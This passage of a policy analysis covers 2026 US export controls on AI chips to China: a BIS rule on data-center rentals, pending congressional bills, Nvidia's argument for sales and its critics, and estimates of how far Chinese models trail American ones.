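- Exporters need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- They also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. An exception covers buyers with American headquarters or parents, but the exporter must report these sales.
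- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls when its designer lacks US approval.

BIS controls goods and technology, but renting out computing time is a service, so the first provision makes the license for the chip depend on whom the data center will serve. This closes the legal route that the May guidance had left open. It also gives cloud companies the problem that chip sellers already had, because a Chinese developer can rent through a shell company as easily as a smuggler can buy through one. The provision's effect will depend largely on what counts as "significant" and on whether data centers have to check who controls their customers.

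The provision on factories deals with a different and perhaps larger gap, the one that had let TSMC make processors for Huawei.

### Chilukuri and Kilcrease turn to Congress

Huang resigned on November 12 after press reports that raised national security concerns, and returned to the job later that month. On the day of the resignation, Rozen (2026) reported in *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely* that lawmakers from both parties were using the episode to push for tougher limits on China's access to chips. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that some lawmakers wanted to examine the Commerce Department as well as Nvidia.

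Chilukuri and a CNAS colleague, Emily Kilcrease, responded with *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*, which CNAS published in November. The article starts from Huang's resignation and, as its title suggests, treats the matter as one for legislators. In October 2023, Chilukuri had been responding to a new regulation and had left it to the government in general to close loopholes. Chilukuri also discussed Nvidia with the broadcaster NDTV. A press article listed on CNAS's *Technology & National Security* page cites Chilukuri in a passage about how the episode had emboldened lawmakers who already supported the chip bills.

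Those bills predate the scandal. Four of them cover most of the gaps that the year had exposed:

| Subject | Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a means of confirming where they are |
| Oversight of sales | AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales |
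| Remote access | Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to the use of controlled chips over the internet |
| Chipmaking tools | MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on tools, and apply American rules to foreign-made tools if they do not |

The Chip Security Act is the closest to Chilukuri's earlier work. It would provide part of the information that his December 2024 paper with Fist and Burga found missing, because it would show where a chip is, though not who is using it.

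The AI OVERWATCH Act addresses the possibility that the administration will license the sales, which better enforcement cannot prevent. A location check on a licensed H200, for example, would only confirm that it was in China, where its license allowed it to be. According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), restricting China's access to the best chips had been a bipartisan position for years until the Trump administration overturned it.

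The Remote Access Security Act overlaps with the November rule. Its main advantage would be permanence, since BIS can withdraw a rule as quickly as it issued one, and companies remembered the reversal on the H20. But a law is slow to change when the technology does. Chilukuri had warned in 2023 that the government would have to keep up with new chip designs, which is easier to do by regulation.

In January 2026, the House passed the remote access bill and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act. In November, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, called for export control legislation in the year-end defense bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA*, 2026). Congress was still weighing its options when Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, according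 to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Two House committees had questioned Huang behind closed doors two days earlier. In *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?*, Dayen (2026) complained that the closed-door session had not focused on Nvidia's business model.

The defense bill matters because Congress passes one every year, while other bills that have not become law expire when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses under a Republican president, and Richard Fontaine, who heads CNAS, thinks stalemate is a real possibility. Chip controls have support in both parties, which improves the chances of these bills, but the president, who has approved the sales, could still veto them.

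### Would selling more chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia mainly argues that the controls give away a source of American power. Dyos (2025) reported in Fortune that Huang has said it is important that China's AI developers work on Nvidia's systems "or at least on American technology". Developers write their software for a particular family of chips, and rewriting it for another takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, their tools and habits reinforce Nvidia's position, and their payments fund its next designs. On this view, a ban gives the United States a few years of advantage but creates a permanent competitor, because developers who have to use Huawei's chips will find the faults, write the missing software and help Huawei build a product it can sell to the rest of the world.

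Matt Pottinger (2026), a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, rejected the premise in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January. He argued that China's main bottleneck in AI is its lack of advanced chips and its inability to make them at scale, and that lifting the controls would remove that bottleneck. He criticized, among others, people who say that China is catching up so fast in chips that America might as well sell to it, and he quoted Huang's November 2025 remark that China would win the AI race.

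The estimates of Huawei's production support Pottinger's position on this point. If Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. Imports would hold Huawei back only once it had chips to spare. The argument about software is harder to dismiss, because developers might put off adapting their code to Huawei's chips if they could get enough of Nvidia's. But that supply also depends on Beijing, which discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and obstructed the H200 in 2026. A government that sees dependence as a danger can let in just enough American chips to cover its shortage while it builds up its own suppliers.

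CSIS researchers make a broader case against the controls. Besides Wessner's doubts about lasting leadership and the familiar worry about Chinese self-sufficiency, they recommended in an earlier analysis against expanding the controls and criticized Washington for using them to raise revenue, support domestic industries and bargain in trade talks. This last criticism is the most damaging for supporters of the controls, because the H200 rule bears it out. A 25 percent tariff does not make a chip safe if it is too dangerous for China to have. Allies whom Washington asks to give up sales for security will notice that it takes a share of the revenue from H200 sales.

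Few supporters of export controls promised lasting leadership, although Chilukuri had hoped for it in 2023. China was still far from self-sufficiency in 2026. Feith compared Huawei's output with an estimated 6.89 million B300 equivalents from the United States, 43 to 111 times as much. If Huawei's output grew sixfold a year and America's fourfold, Huawei would still need more than nine years to catch up. However, CSIS's objection concerns the trend, and a single year's figures don't show how fast Huawei is growing.

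US firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Stanford data that the American Action Forum cites. Nvidia supplied 67 percent, Google 18 and Amazon 11, so the data sort chips by supplier, and an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center counts as American. The figure measures how much the world relies on American chips, which supports both the case for controls and Nvidia's case for selling, but it does not measure how much compute China has.

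Chatham House objects that limits on hardware will not stop Chinese AI by themselves. Supporters of the controls can accept this, since it is a reason to close the rental route and guard American models as well as a reason to doubt the controls. But it weakens any claim that a large lead in chips must produce a large lead in AI.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap from benchmark scores. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the cybersecurity gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months.

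These gaps are much smaller than the difference in chip production would suggest. Suppose China had only Huawei's output, and both sides' hardware grew fourfold a year and their methods improved equally. By the conversion from compute to time used for the 2023 rules, a rival with between 1/43 and 1/111 of the leader's compute would be 19 to 23 months behind. A gap of three months corresponds to having slightly more than half of the leader's compute, and a gap of six and a half months to having about a quarter.

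Critics can fairly take this as evidence that the controls have not given American developers a long lead in publicly available models. One reason is that Chinese developers have, besides Huawei's chips, a large supply of Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented. American companies also divide their compute among several competing developers and use much of it to serve customers, while a Chinese company needs to match only one of those developers in one training run.

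In Raschka's comparison, the best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Export controls don't keep Amazon from getting chips, so some of the gap between an open model and the leaders must come from other causes, such as a company's skill, its spending and what it chooses to release. Beijing announced draft export controls in late 2026 that might restrict the release of open-weight models, according to CNAS. If Chinese companies kept their best models at home, the gap on public benchmarks would widen without any loss of Chinese ability.

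Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have done without the controls. One would expect a three-month gap if the controls had achieved almost nothing, but also if Chinese developers were good enough to catch up and only a shortage of chips had stopped them. Comparing the gap before and after October 2022 would not show which explanation is right, because spending, training methods and the rules themselves all changed in those years, and Nvidia was legally selling China fairly powerful chips for much of the time.

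Comparing Chinese developers with each other would provide better evidence. If those that lost access to Nvidia chips fell behind similar companies that kept it, the controls would be a likely cause. The November rule may provide such a test, since it should hurt developers that rent compute abroad more than those with their own data centers. Benchmarks would measure only part of the effect, because a developer short of chips may still train one excellent model but be unable to run it for many customers.
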